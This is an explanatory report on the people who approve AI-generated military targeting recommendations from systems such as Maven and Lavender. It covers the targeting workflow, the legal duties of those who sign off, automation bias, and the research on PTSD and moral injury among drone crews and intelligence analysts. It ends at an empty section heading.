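# Psychological stress on people who approve AI targeting recommendations, and how organisations handle their mistakes

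## Who approves AI target recommendations, and what does the work involve?

In targeting, armed forces choose what to attack, match a weapon or other means to it, and check the result. Over the past decade, some have added software that searches drone video, satellite images, intercepted communications and written reports for possible targets. An *AI target recommendation* is a person, object or place that this software proposes as a target, ranks, or assembles into a strike option, for a human to accept or reject. An *approver* is anyone whose acceptance moves the recommendation towards action. This can be an intelligence analyst, a targeting officer, a legal adviser, a commander or a police officer.

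People who approve AI target recommendations are responsible for decisions, some of them lethal, based on information they did not gather and may be unable to re-examine. Psychologists have studied the stress of related jobs, such as operating armed drones, far more than the stress of this one. The work itself is easier to document than the stress it causes, but the public record consists mainly of military doctrine, officials' speeches, vendors' demonstrations and press reports. These sources describe how approvers should work, which may differ from how they actually work under pressure.

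### From a detection to a damage assessment

In US forces, the first person to see an AI target recommendation, such as a warehouse marked as a possible weapons store, may well see it on the Maven Smart System, which Palantir develops. Tom's Hardware's *Pentagon formalizes Palantir's Maven AI as a core military system* (2026) describes a screen with yellow boxes around potential targets and blue outlines around friendly forces and no-strike zones. Image-recognition models trained on millions of labelled pictures find and classify the objects, and another tool suggests which weapons platform and munition to use.

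A user who accepts the yellow box moves it into a "workflow" for military leaders to consider. In *The Pentagon keeps promising to follow the law when using AI*, Lyngaas reports a demonstration by Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, who said that staff used to move detections by hand across eight or nine systems. That was slow, but it probably gave several people a chance to look at each detection again. A smoother workflow has fewer of these chances unless someone builds them in.

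Analysts still have to establish what the warehouse in the yellow box is for. Under the 2021 edition of the US Air Force's *Air Force Doctrine Publication 3-60, Targeting*, a potential target matters only as far as it enables the enemy to do something that the commander wants to stop. The publication acknowledges that function is often impossible to observe directly and that establishing it takes inference, even speculation. Software that recognises shapes in images helps most with what a thing looks like. To find out whether the warehouse holds rockets or rice, an analyst may need intercepted calls, informants or weeks of watching the traffic. At this stage the analyst can correct the location, discount a source, ask for more surveillance or drop the target. An analyst who stands by the target submits a nomination with a folder of evidence.

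Specialists from the wider intelligence community then vet the nomination. They check whether the intelligence is accurate and record any nearby civilian concerns and any intelligence that the force would lose by attacking. Targeting staff next validate the target in consultation with other experts. They ask, among other things, whether it is consistent with the law of war, whether it is politically or culturally sensitive, what collateral damage is likely, and what would follow from *not* attacking it. Validation continues until the force strikes the target or drops it, so staff have to recheck details that can change within days, such as whether a warehouse is still empty.

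Weapons specialists work out which munition would produce the effect the commander wants, and collateral damage analysts estimate the harm to people and buildings nearby. They can propose a different munition, aim point, fuse setting or strike time, which may make an unacceptable strike acceptable. The US Air Force instruction *Support to Unit Level Targeting* (8 June 2026) applies when targeting staff at a flying unit change the weapon solution sent by headquarters. It requires them to have the officer with authority over the engagement validate the change before the mission. It also requires collateral damage analysts to pass an accredited course and a comprehensive evaluation, and staff who measure target coordinates have their own certification programme. The instruction sets no equivalent qualification for judging software recommendations.

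A judge advocate, a military lawyer who serves within the command, advises on the law of war and on the rules of engagement, which are the force's own limits on when it may use weapons. The lawyer can object, ask for more evidence or suggest conditions, but the commander decides. Global Security Review's *Why the First AI War Is Still a Human Struggle* cites the US Army's targeting manual, FM 3-60, which makes commanders the final approval authority for both targeting and the level of risk.

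In planned operations, staff rank the validated targets in a list, and the joint force commander, or an air commander acting on their behalf, approves all or part of it. Targets that are especially sensitive because of likely civilian harm or political consequences go to national authorities. The commander can remove a target or demand more proof, but has little means of redoing the analysis. Voss (2025) points out in *The overlooked importance of intelligence analysis in IHL* that a leader's certainty about what a target is and what it is worth almost always rests on intelligence analysis. Targets that turn up too late for the planned list go through "dynamic" targeting, in which people have to make the same judgements before the chance to strike passes.

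After the strike, targeting staff at the unit review weapon video and report what they see. They first assess whether the weapon hit. Further work covers the munition's performance and collateral damage, and supports any investigation. An analyst can therefore log an accurate hit on a target that was misidentified, such as a warehouse full of rice. Approvers are likely to hear about a missed aim point much sooner than about a mistaken identification, which they may never hear about.

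Other forces follow a broadly similar order. *The Use of the 'Lavender' in Gaza and the Law of Targeting* (Andersin, 2025) recounts press reports that Israeli analysts reviewed the Lavender system's recommendations of people to target and passed some to commanders, but warns that these reports are hard to verify.

### How widely US forces use Maven

Maven began in 2017 as a project to label drone imagery. A 2024 contract extended it to thousands of users at five combatant commands, the headquarters that run US operations (Albon, 2024, *Palantir wins contract to expand access to Project Maven AI tools*). By March 2026 every combatant command had it. That month Deputy Secretary Steve Feinberg ordered the Pentagon to make Maven a program of record by the end of September, which would give it stable long-term funding. *Pentagon to Use Palantir AI as Core Military System* (Newsmax, 2026), which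 carries the Reuters account of his letter, calls Maven the military's primary AI operating system. According to Stanley, it has replaced "six, eight, ten" older data-analysis systems (Croxton, 2026, *Maven is becoming the Pentagon’s everything app*).

The Maven Smart System had about 50,000 users in January 2026 and more than 100,000 in September, according to James Mazol, a deputy undersecretary of defense quoted in *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026). *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide* (Terrill, 2026) reports that the Marine Corps opened Maven to all its commands, including the reserves, in October, and that about 5,500 Marines had used it in the month before an August training summit.

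Most Maven users probably approve no targets. Marines also use the system to file routine situation reports, and ExecutiveGov's *Cameron Stanley* (2026) lists logistics, force readiness and budgeting among its newer uses. The user count is therefore at best a loose upper bound on the number of people who approve targets through Maven.

Strike figures give a better sense of the load. Stanley credited Maven with helping US forces hit 13,000 targets in 38 days of Operation Epic Fury, the 2026 campaign against Iran, or about 340 a day. Officials put the total for the first 96 hours at more than 2,000. Vice Admiral Frank Whitworth, who headed the agency then in charge of Maven, said at a Palantir conference that it can generate 1,000 recommendations an hour. Tom's Hardware also relays a report that about 20 people in the 18th Airborne Corps matched the targeting output of a 2,000-person cell from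 the 2003 Iraq war. These figures all come from people with a stake in the programme or from second-hand reports. They don't include the most useful number, which is how many recommendations humans refused.

### The doctrine of April 2026, and where autonomous weapons begin

The Pentagon revised its joint targeting doctrine, which applies across the military services, in April 2026 but has not released the text. The fullest account is a Bloomberg report from June 2026, published in The Straits Times as *Pentagon sees broader role for AI in setting military targets*. The doctrine describes current practice as "human in the loop", meaning that a human initiates actions, and describes a future of "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring".

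Today software may find the warehouse, rank it and suggest which bomb to use, but nothing further happens until a person acts. On a natural reading of the second arrangement, the process would continue unless a person stopped it, so an approver who did nothing would in effect have consented.

That passage is in a new chapter on the future of targeting. *CJCSM 5120.01D*, the Joint Chiefs of Staff's manual for writing and revising joint doctrine, provides for a "futures chapter", so the passage is best read as an outlook rather than a current procedure. Elsewhere the revised doctrine is more cautious, warning against over-reliance on AI output without human oversight. It leaves commanders responsible for priorities, effects and timing, whatever tool their staff used. It also calls for "unambiguous ethical guidelines" on AI-enhanced decisions but does not provide them.

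The same revision adds material on civilian-harm mitigation, which covers the staff, data and procedures meant to foresee, prevent, investigate and answer for harm to civilians. The US Air Force added similar requirements when it reissued its own targeting doctrine on 1 May, according to its *Doctrine Quarterly* (2026). On 26 May Admiral Brad Cooper, who commanded US forces in the Middle East, reminded his subordinates that protecting civilian life is part of planning and targeting (Breaking Defense, *In memo to CENTCOM commanders, Cooper warns of duty to protect civilians*, 2026). The joint doctrine also expects AI to speed up operations, so approvers in 2026 are under orders to work faster while taking more care.

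Maven is decision-support software that recommends targets, and Palantir says humans remain responsible for selecting and approving them. An autonomous weapon, once a person activates it, selects and engages targets with no further human action. A 2023 Pentagon directive requires that autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but Lyngaas notes that it leaves "appropriate" open to interpretation.

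The line between the two is clear in engineering but less clear in use. *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* (2026), an opinion piece in Foreign Policy In Focus, argues that a person who sees only the final recommendation, cannot inspect the data behind it and has seconds to decide is not exercising meaningful independent judgement. That seems right, but the article gives no measurements of how often approvers work under such conditions.

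### What the law asks of an approver

The law of armed conflict puts duties on the people who plan and decide on attacks, whatever software they use. They must do everything feasible to verify that a target is military. They must also take feasible precautions to spare civilians, for example in their choice of weapon or timing. If it becomes clear that the target is not military or that the attack would be unlawful, they must cancel or suspend it.

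Additional Protocol I of 1977, a treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions, requires attackers to treat a person as a civilian if they are in doubt about that person's status. If they are in doubt about whether a normally civilian building, such as a house or a school, is in military use, they must presume that it is not. The United States has not ratified the protocol, but since 2023 the Pentagon's law-of-war manual has directed US forces to presume that people and objects are protected unless the available information indicates that they are military objectives. Neither text sets a percentage for doubt, so an approver who sees a confidence score still has to decide how much uncertainty counts as doubt in the legal sense.

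Gary Corn, a former deputy legal counsel to the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, told Lyngaas that investigators looking into a mistaken strike would ask whether it was reasonable to rely on the intelligence and, by extension, on any AI output. Andersin concludes that commanders need a better technical understanding of these systems and enough time to verify their output.

### Mistakes, and injuries to the people who make them

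An approver makes a *wrongful approval* when they accept a recommendation they should have rejected on the facts they had or could reasonably have obtained. For example, a commander might approve a strike on a warehouse although the force's own images from that morning show families sheltering there. If the families had instead arrived unseen ten minutes before impact, the approval may not have been wrongful, even though the deaths would be the same. An approver makes a *wrongful rejection* when they refuse a recommendation that was in fact valid, such as when an analyst dismisses a rocket launcher as a water tank and it fires the next day.

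Face recognition shows how software can introduce errors before a person reviews its output. A system that compares a face with a database returns a probability, not a definite answer, so someone has to choose the score above which it reports a match. Andersin explains that raising this threshold reduces false matches but increases missed ones. A false match leads to a wrongful approval only if a person accepts it without adequate checks, but the approver cannot correct a missed match because they never see it.

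In this report, security targeting includes police officers acting on face-recognition matches. Like military approvers, these officers receive a machine-generated recommendation about a particular person, decide whether to trust it, and are accountable for the result. They work under the law of arrest instead of the law of war, and the usual harm is a wrongful arrest rather than a death.

*Automation bias* is the tendency to rely on a machine's output, or on the absence of a warning from it, instead of checking for oneself. Reliance on a missing warning is harder to notice. For example, an analyst may see no blue no-strike outline around a building and so not look up whether it is a clinic. That analyst has relied on the machine just as much as one who accepts a yellow box at a glance.

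*Post-traumatic stress disorder* (PTSD) and *moral injury* are different kinds of psychological harm, though people often use the terms together. PTSD is a diagnosed condition of intrusive memories, avoidance, low mood and heightened alertness after traumatic exposure. An analyst may have it if, months after watching bodies pulled from rubble on a video feed, they still see the bodies at night, startle at noises, feel numb and avoid the operations room. Moral injury, which is not a formal diagnosis, is lasting guilt, shame or loss of trust after doing, failing to prevent, witnessing or being ordered into something that violates one's moral beliefs. A legal adviser who learns that a strike she cleared a year earlier killed a family may have no nightmares but still be unable to forgive herself or believe her commanders again.

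## What does remote strike work do to mental health?

No published study appears to have measured PTSD, moral injury or general distress in people who approve AI target recommendations. Journalists have interviewed a few Israeli users of Lavender, but these interviews can't show how common a reaction is. The closest groups researchers have studied are military drone crews and the intelligence analysts who support them, almost all American.

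Most people who do remote strike work do not develop PTSD. Estimates for drone crews range from zero to about 6%, and much of the variation comes from how researchers counted cases. Fewer studies have examined moral injury, but they suggest that lasting distress is most closely tied to civilian deaths and the feeling of having helped to cause them.

### Counting PTSD in drone crews

A US Air Force drone crew has a pilot, who flies the aircraft and fires its weapons, and a sensor operator, who controls the camera and guides the missile. A mission intelligence coordinator passes information between them and analysts elsewhere. *An analysis of post-traumatic stress symptoms in United States Air Force drone operators* (Chappelle, Goodman and colleagues, 2014) surveyed people in all three jobs. Commanders emailed the Predator and Reaper crews based in the continental United States a link to an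 anonymous questionnaire, and 1,084 people (49%) took part.

On the questionnaire, the military version of the PTSD Checklist, respondents rate how much each of 17 symptoms has bothered them over the past month, from 1 (not at all) to 5 (extremely). Chappelle and colleagues counted anyone who reported at least one symptom of intrusion, three of avoidance and two of heightened arousal, each rated 3 or above. Forty-seven people did, or 4.3%. A stricter method, which counts only people whose ratings add up to 50 or more out of a possible 85, gives 17 people, or 1.6%, from the same answers.

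The survey had no control group. Chappelle and colleagues compared their 4.3% with published rates of 4% to 18% for troops returning from war zones, but those rates come from other studies with their own measures. An earlier Air Force survey, from 2010, allows a more direct comparison. About 5% of its drone operators scored 50 or more, while the PTSD rate among airmen in other jobs was 2%. The share of drone operators scoring 50 or more fell from 5% to 1.6% between the two surveys, perhaps partly because the Air Force had since placed psychologists in drone units, but the survey had also moved from in person to online.

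*Combat and operational risk factors for post-traumatic stress disorder symptom criteria* (2019), a later study by the same research group, used a newer version of the checklist and covered 715 drone personnel who had witnessed at least one traumatic event in real time. It found that 6.15% of them met the symptom criteria. The later survey left out everyone who had not witnessed such an event, so this result doesn't show that crews' health had worsened since 2014.

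Medical records show much lower numbers. In the Armed Forces Health Surveillance Center's *Medical Surveillance Monthly Report*, Otto and Webber (2013) compared records from October 2003 to December 2011 for 709 Air Force drone pilots and 5,256 pilots of crewed aircraft who had deployed to Iraq or Afghanistan. Clinicians had diagnosed PTSD in three of the drone pilots and 20 of the pilots of crewed aircraft.

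The drone pilots had 25.0 cases of mental health diagnoses and counselling per 1,000 person-years, compared with 15.9 for the other pilots. Most of that gap disappeared when Otto and Webber adjusted for age, deployments, time in service and earlier mental health problems. The adjusted ratio was 1.1 (95% confidence interval 0.9 to 1.5), which is consistent with no difference. The two groups also overlap in experience, because most of the drone pilots had previously deployed as pilots of crewed aircraft. Only 82 of the 709 had never deployed.

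*Remote Warfare with Intimate Consequences*, a review by Norrholm, Maples-Keller and colleagues of the literature up to September 2023, describes a longer run of Air Force records that extends to mid-2019 and includes sensor operators and intelligence coordinators as well as pilots. Pilots of both kinds had fewer mental health problems than people in other Air Force jobs, while the other crew members had about as many as people in those jobs. But these crew members had a rate of PTSD 32% higher than people in other Air Force jobs, after adjustment for age, sex, race and deployments. This may be the more useful figure, because their work is closer to an approver's than a pilot's is.

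The US Army's drone operators are enlisted soldiers who carry out surveillance and find targets, and some of their aircraft carry missiles. *Post-Traumatic Stress Disorder Among U.S. Army Drone Operators* (Nelson, Wilson and Kurina, 2022) compared 2,856 of them with about 676,000 other enlisted soldiers between 2012 and 2014. After adjustment for factors including how recently each soldier had been in combat, the operators were 34% less likely to be diagnosed with PTSD. They were also 35% less likely to be screened for it, and those who were screened scored about the same as other soldiers. Operators may have been screened less often because fewer of them were in distress, or because clinicians didn't think to look for PTSD in someone who works at a screen.

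In *Prevalence of Posttraumatic Stress Disorder in Remotely Piloted Aircraft Operators*, Wood, Chappelle and colleagues used clinical interviews as well as questionnaires to assess 85 pilots and sensor operators from two squadrons. They found no current case of PTSD due to remote warfare, but with a sample that small, the true rate could be as high as about 3.5%.

### Why anonymous surveys find more than medical records

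A medical record shows PTSD only if the person sought care and a clinician made the diagnosis. Air Force pilots have strong reasons to avoid both. Otto and Webber explain that a mental health diagnosis grounds a pilot immediately. The pilot can't apply to fly again until treatment has worked and they have then gone, typically, six months to a year without symptoms or medication. Meanwhile the pilot may lose flight pay and fall behind for promotion. Counselling without a diagnosis doesn't have these consequences.

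In the Air Force records up to 2019, drone pilots had less than half the rate of mental and behavioural health diagnoses that people in other jobs had, but a 32% higher rate of sleep disorders. Shift work probably explains some of the higher rate. Pilots may also tell doctors that they sleep badly but leave out what keeps them awake, because poor sleep is safer to report.

Surveys may overstate the rate if people in distress are keener to answer, or understate it if those people stay away because they doubt the promise of anonymity. A checklist can't establish a diagnosis, and a quarter of the 2014 respondents had deployed to combat before they joined a drone unit, so some of their symptoms may date from then. Surveys also count symptoms over the past month, while records studies count new diagnoses over years. A true rate in the low single digits would fit all this evidence reasonably well.

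### Why most crew members do not develop PTSD

Most troops do not develop PTSD even after ground combat, so a low rate among drone crews isn't surprising in itself. Drone crews also aren't being shot at, which removes one of the main triggers. Norrholm and colleagues suggest that this physical safety may keep the body's stress response below that of troops on the battlefield, although crews do become physically aroused before a strike. Selection probably helps too. Air Force pilots are college graduates who have passed psychological and behavioural screening, which may partly explain why their records look better than those of their enlisted crewmates.

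Some crew members feel pride or satisfaction in the work. Their reaction to a killing depends partly on whether it protected troops on the ground, whether it harmed bystanders and how well the team held together. Responsibility is also shared among the people who identify the target, the commander and the crew. Norrholm and colleagues, drawing on the psychologist Albert Bandura, point out that each of them can place some of the blame on the others. Bandura called this and similar ways of escaping self-blame *moral disengagement*. It may protect people's peace of mind, but it doesn't make the strike any more justified.

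Studies of serving personnel also miss those who have left. Colon Rivera, Tett and colleagues (2026) suggest in *A Model of Moral Injury Antecedents in U.S. Air Force RPA Personnel* that crew members who experience the most morally injurious events may be more likely to leave. If so, surveys of those who remain will understate the harm.

### Far from the target, close to the picture

Military writers have traditionally held that killing becomes easier with distance, because someone who drops a bomb from high altitude does not see the wounds or hear the screams. A drone crew, however, may watch a man from 7,000 miles away for weeks as he eats, sleeps and plays with his children. After the strike, they often keep the camera on the site to assess damage and casualties.

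Blair and House, whose work Norrholm and colleagues discuss, use the term "cognitive combat intimacy" for the attachment to a target that crews develop from watching a sharp picture for a long time. The attachment is one-sided, since the person on the screen doesn't know the crew exists.

Norrholm and colleagues describe a former sensor operator, whom they call Tom. His crew had watched a man for several weeks before receiving permission to strike his farmhouse, and Tom guided the missile. A wounded person then came out of the back of the house carrying a small child who was not moving. A clinical interview later confirmed that Tom had PTSD. He had nightmares and intrusive memories of the child's body, blamed himself, and avoided birthday parties and cookouts.

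Being far away may remove most of the fear for one's own life, while a clear view still leaves room for guilt and grief. This would explain why crews can have low rates of PTSD and still include people who describe themselves as badly hurt. It remains a hypothesis, and cases like Tom's show that the two kinds of harm can occur together.

### Long hours, watching, images and civilian deaths

Overwork is the most widespread strain. In the 2014 survey, 39% of crew members worked more than 50 hours a week, and most changed shifts every 30 or 60 days. Trouble sleeping was the most common symptom. About a third of crew members who did not meet the PTSD criteria reported it.

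People who worked more than 50 hours a week were 2.4 times as likely to meet the criteria as those who worked less (95% confidence interval 1.0 to 5.2). People with more than two years at their station were 2.6 times as likely as those with less time there (1.2 to 5.6). These associations are shaky. Together the two factors explained only about 3% of the variation in who met the criteria, and both associations weakened and missed the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance when Chappelle and colleagues also accounted for age, rank, shift pattern and other characteristics. People who spend longer at the screen have probably seen more deaths, but the survey did not ask which events they had witnessed.

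Drawing on several studies, Norrholm and colleagues conclude that overwork and a perceived lack of meaning are the best predictors of distress in drone crews. Distress is much broader than PTSD. A crew member can be exhausted and miserable because of the rota without having any traumatic memory.

The evidence on prolonged watching is thinner and comes mostly from clinical cases and crews' own accounts. Crews seem less reluctant to kill a man they have seen planting bombs than one they have mostly seen with his family. But watching someone for weeks, killing him and then viewing his body usually come together, so it is hard to say how much of the harm comes from the watching alone.

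Intelligence analysts outside the crew have often seen comparable images. Military psychologists who worked inside US Air Force intelligence units used focus groups and surveys to ask analysts what they had seen and heard in video, still pictures and audio. The analysts had been exposed to disturbing events as much as, or more than, a sample of special operations troops. Post-traumatic stress was higher among analysts who had witnessed certain events, such as American casualties, civilian casualties and enemy atrocities. Who is being hurt therefore seems to matter, as well as how graphic the picture is. Tennies (2019), in the *Air & Space Power Journal*, reported that almost a quarter of analysts in remote operations had "mental health injuries", but that is a far looser category than PTSD.

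Civilian deaths have the clearest link to PTSD symptoms. In the 2019 survey, people were more likely to meet the PTSD symptom criteria if they had more often seen enemy forces kill bystanders, or more often felt they shared responsibility for a bystander's injury or death. It made no difference whether the risk to bystanders had been anticipated.

Both links were statistically significant, so chance is an unlikely explanation, but they could still be small. Only 6.15% of the whole group met the criteria for PTSD, so even if the rate were two or three times higher among people who had seen civilians die, most of them would not have it. The direction of cause and effect is also uncertain, because people who already feel guilty or depressed may be quicker to judge that a death was partly their fault.

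In a 2026 study, Colon Rivera and colleagues asked a similar question about moral injury. About 370 active-duty drone personnel reported how often they had experienced each of 16 kinds of combat event, and the researchers compared the answers with scores on a questionnaire, the Moral Injury Events Scale. Events that involved non-combatants and events for which the person felt responsible had especially strong links to moral injury. Overall exposure to these events was about twice as strongly related to moral injury as support from colleagues and leaders was. This comparison uses partial eta-squared, roughly the share of otherwise unexplained variation in the scores that a factor accounts for.

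Support from leaders mattered mainly for feelings of betrayal. The researchers also tested whether support softened the effect of the events. About 10% to 15% of these tests gave significant results, two to three times the share expected by chance, and some of the patterns went against the idea that support acts as a buffer.

### What a PTSD questionnaire can miss

None of the 17 items on the 2014 checklist mentions guilt, shame or loss of trust. A legal adviser who cleared a strike that killed a family might report on the checklist that she feels cut off from other people, has lost interest in things she used to enjoy and can't concentrate. However harshly she judges herself, she will not meet the criteria unless she also has intrusive memories or dreams, or becomes upset at reminders.

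The current edition of the American diagnostic manual, DSM-5, closed part of this gap in 2013. It recognises trauma that people witness through a screen if this is part of their job. It also covers negative beliefs such as "I am a bad person". A diagnosis still requires symptoms of intrusion, avoidance and heightened arousal.

Norrholm and colleagues argue that guilt and shame may dominate drone crews' reactions so much that they fall just short of a PTSD diagnosis. They cite a study of 40 crew members in which 30% had symptoms below the diagnostic threshold and none had probable PTSD. Popular accounts tend to blur the distinction between these reactions and PTSD. The Military.com feature *The War You Never Leave* (2025) introduces moral injury and then illustrates it with the 4.3% figure from the 2014 survey, which is for PTSD symptoms.

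Questionnaires about moral injury also have weaknesses. The Moral Injury Events Scale has nine items about things people did, witnessed or suffered that they regard as moral violations or betrayals. Someone can score highly because a troubling event took place, whether or not it left a lasting injury. Part of the 2026 result is therefore almost automatic, since a person who has watched civilians die is likely to agree that they have witnessed something wrong, even if they sleep well and still trust their commanders. The link with non-combatant events was especially strong for the scale's witnessing items.

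Researchers also disagree about whether the scale measures two separate things or three, and they have no agreed score at which a person has moral injury. The drone studies therefore show correlations with moral injury but give no firm estimate of how many people have it.

### From drone crews to approvers

Approvers' jobs vary widely in how much they resemble drone work. An analyst who watches a site for weeks has much the same view as a sensor operator, and staff who review weapon video after a strike may see the same bodies. A lawyer or commander may see only a map, a confidence score, a few still images and an estimate of civilian harm. They see much less up close, so they presumably have fewer of the intrusive images that come from close viewing.

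Working from recordings may still be harmful. Norrholm and colleagues describe a woman they call Jane, who spent six years investigating possible drone errors and often had to watch the same footage repeatedly. She developed guilt, a strong startle reaction and nightmares in which she was inside the events. A clinical interview confirmed PTSD, but she protested that she couldn't have it because "I just watched videos". An approver who has to review the record of a mistaken strike could be in a similar position.

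Felt responsibility is probably the risk factor that carries over most directly to approvers. An approver who accepts an estimate of civilian harm knows the risk in advance, and in *Combat and operational risk factors for post-traumatic stress disorder symptom criteria*, foreseeing the risk did not appear to protect people from symptoms. But approvers can only feel guilty about deaths they know of. If a commander first learns of them years later, from an investigator or a journalist, a survey taken before then would not detect any distress over them.

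Refusing a target can also cause guilt. Drone pilots have described something like survivor's guilt when they could not save troops under fire. An analyst who wrongly rejects a target may feel much the same if soldiers die as a result, and studies that cover only strikes would miss this.

Long hours and rotating shifts are likely to affect approvers in any campaign that runs day and night. Approvers may differ more from drone crews in the number of decisions they make. A drone crew can spend weeks on one person, while an approver in a fast campaign may deal with many targets in a shift. No one knows whether many brief decisions are less stressful than a few long ones, and the drone studies can't answer this because they mostly record hours worked and events witnessed.

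Approvers who don't fly can't lose flying status, so their medical records might be more complete than pilots'. But many need a security clearance, and fear of losing it can keep people from talking about their work. Most also didn't go through pilot selection, so the low rates among pilots are a poor guide to how lawyers and analysts would fare.

The drone studies are even less useful for understanding police officers who act on face-recognition matches, because these officers meet the person they arrest and may hear about a mistake within days.

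## Does an AI recommendation lighten the moral burden or add to it?

Among drone crews, feeling responsible for bystanders' deaths is associated with PTSD symptoms, and it may matter just as much for people who approve AI recommendations. The software might ease that feeling, because the decision no longer seems entirely theirs, or make it worse, because they have to answer for a death they had no real chance to judge.

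"Burden" can mean the guilt a person feels or the responsibility they bear, and these don't always match. An analyst may feel no guilt after acting recklessly, or may take care and still feel guilty about deaths that no one could have foreseen. The evidence on what approvers feel comes from interviews with a few Israeli officers and from laboratory studies in which participants only played the role. Most of the writing on approvers' responsibility is philosophical argument.

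### Six officers' accounts of Lavender

The fullest public testimony from people who approved AI target recommendations probably comes from six Israeli intelligence officers, who spoke to the journalist Yuval Abraham for +972 Magazine's *‘Lavender’* (2024). All six had served in the Gaza war that began in October 2023 and used AI to generate targets. The Guardian's *‘The machine did it coldly’* (2024) draws on the same interviews.

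The officers said Lavender analysed surveillance data on most of Gaza's 2.3 million residents. It gave almost all of them a score from 1 to 100 for how likely they were to belong to the military wing of Hamas or of Palestinian Islamic Jihad. Its developers in Unit 8200, an Israeli intelligence unit comparable to the US National Security Agency, fed it information about known members, and it searched for other people with similar characteristics. The unit's commander had earlier written a book about this kind of system, without naming Lavender. His examples of incriminating characteristics include being in a WhatsApp group with a known militant and changing phones every few months.

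A score makes someone a target only once somebody chooses a cut-off. Four of the officers said that Lavender at one stage listed up to 37,000 men. A senior officer, whom +972 Magazine calls B., said that the number depended on where staff set the cut-off, and that they lowered it on days when they ran out of targets. When they defined a Hamas operative more broadly, Lavender also listed police officers and civil defence workers. According to a source who had worked with the team that trained Lavender, the training data also included civil defence workers. This would have made the software more likely to pick out civilians.

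About two weeks into the war, intelligence staff manually checked a random sample of several hundred of Lavender's targets and found that it had correctly identified affiliation with Hamas 90% of the time. The army then let officers adopt its lists without checking the raw intelligence. With a 10% error rate, a list of 37,000 would include 3,700 people wrongly marked, though the army did not necessarily strike everyone on the list. The error rate was probably higher whenever staff lowered the cut-off, because this added people who looked less like known militants.

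The officers said that the only check left before bombing a supposed junior militant's house was whether the target was a man, because the armed groups have no women in their ranks. B. said he spent 20 seconds on each target and did dozens a day, apparently by listening to a voice. That would catch a phone that a militant had given to his wife, but not one he had given to his son or brother, which B. described as a common error. B. said that if the voice was male, they had permission to bomb, subject to an examination of collateral damage. Two sources said the army accepted 15 or 20 civilian deaths for one junior militant in the first weeks. Another source said they had personally authorised the bombing of hundreds of homes.

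At 20 seconds each, checking three dozen targets takes 12 minutes, so B.'s own share of the checking left him time to spend longer on each man. By his account, the army had decided that a longer check wasn't worth the time.

### Why the machine "made it easier"

B. said he had more faith in Lavender, a "statistical mechanism", than in a soldier who had lost a friend two days earlier. Everyone around him, like B. himself, had lost people in the Hamas attack of 7 October. "The machine did it coldly," he said. "And that made it easier." This reason for trusting Lavender has little to do with its accuracy.

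B. seems to have taken comfort in the machine's lack of anger. A list produced by software may have felt less like revenge than one drawn up by grieving colleagues, and revenge was a reasonable worry. Another of the officers said the army's policy on casualties was so permissive that it had "an element of revenge". B.'s words are often read as an attempt to hand his guilt to a computer, but he doesn't quite say that.

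The comfort was only partly justified. People still chose the cut-off, the training data and the number of civilian deaths they would accept, and they could make those choices in anger. The officers also gave no error rate for human analysts working under the same conditions, so their accounts don't show whether Lavender deserved more trust than the grieving soldier.

Other officers described different ways of living with the work. One said that the army treated mistakes "statistically": an officer who didn't know whether the machine was right about a particular man went ahead because it was right often enough. This shifts attention from the man to the error rate, which is hard to feel guilty about. Another officer said that if an attack fell through "you don't care", because another 36,000 targets were waiting. That sounds more like numbness than relief, and a long enough list might produce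 it even if people had compiled it by hand. A third called the low-ranking men "garbage targets", yet found bombing them more ethical than toppling evacuated high-rises as a deterrent. This officer was comparing the work with something he or she considered worse, and people can make that kind of comparison without any software.

An essay by the Prindle Institute (2024), an ethics centre, discusses these remarks and objects that a computer is not an agent, so Lavender could only *seem* to relieve its users of their decisions. It argues that the sense of detachment dulls the conscience and that the people being bombed suffer as a result. Zach Campbell, a surveillance researcher, similarly calls the ways the army used these systems "human decisions" in +972 Magazine's *Why human agency is still central to Israel’s AI-powered warfare*.

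The objection that responsibility stayed with people is surely correct. But an approver who wrongly believes they are less responsible may still feel better, so the objection does not refute the psychological hypothesis. It does make the relief more worrying, because a person who feels less responsible than they are has less reason to check carefully.

+972 Magazine and the Guardian disagree about who made the remark about 20 seconds. +972 attributes it to B., who also said that the machine "made it easier". The Guardian attributes it to "another Lavender user", who also said that he or she had "zero added value as a human". If +972 is right, the same man felt relieved by the machine and felt that his approval added nothing. Abraham conducted the interviews, so his magazine is perhaps more reliable on this point, but outsiders cannot check the attribution.

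### The military's denial, and the trouble with unnamed sources

The Israeli military rejects much of this. In a statement published in full in The Guardian's *Israel Defence Forces’ response to claims about use of ‘Lavender’ AI database* (2024), it describes Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources and denies using AI to identify terrorist operatives or to predict whether someone is one. It says analysts must independently examine each target, and commanders must weigh the expected military advantage and civilian harm of every strike. A military spokesman, Nadav Shoshani, defended the use of Lavender on 7 April 2024, four days after the story broke (UPI, 2024).

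Most of that describes what the rules require, whereas the officers described what they did. Elliott, in *Expedient or Reckless*, notes that the military never explicitly denied the 20-second review. He thinks both sides may be telling the truth: engineers built Lavender to help analysts, but the army used it to validate targets in the first weeks of the war. He points to the pace of the bombing. The Israeli Air Force announced that it had hit 3,600 targets in the first 100 hours, or 36 an hour, which is hard to reconcile with careful individual review. But analysts may have validated some of these targets before the war, and the total doesn't show how many came from Lavender.

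Elliott also reports that two Israeli academics, Tal Mimran and Gal Dahan, defend the process. They say Lavender's output is only a preliminary step, and that legal advisers and more senior intelligence officers examine it afterwards. Mimran says these reviewers sometimes send targets back. If so, B. may have felt like a rubber stamp partly because he saw only his own stage of the process. Having several stages of review would also let each person in the chain count on someone else to catch a mistake.

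A former military lawyer named Cox, commenting below the article, objected to its account of how targeting works and warned against building a case on unnamed sources. The warning is fair, since Fortune said in *Israel’s reported use of AI in its Gaza war may explain thousands* (Meyer, 2024) that it could not verify the officers' accounts. Human Rights Watch (2024) sent the Israeli military detailed questions in May 2024 and had received no answer when it published its findings that September.

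Even if entirely true, the testimony is weak evidence about mental health. Officers with doubts may have been more willing to talk, although B. and at least one other source defended the system. The published interviews are mostly about how the army picked its targets, with a few remarks about feelings, and they took place within six months of the events. They show that a machine *can* make the work feel easier for an approver, but not how long the relief lasts.

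### Blame without control

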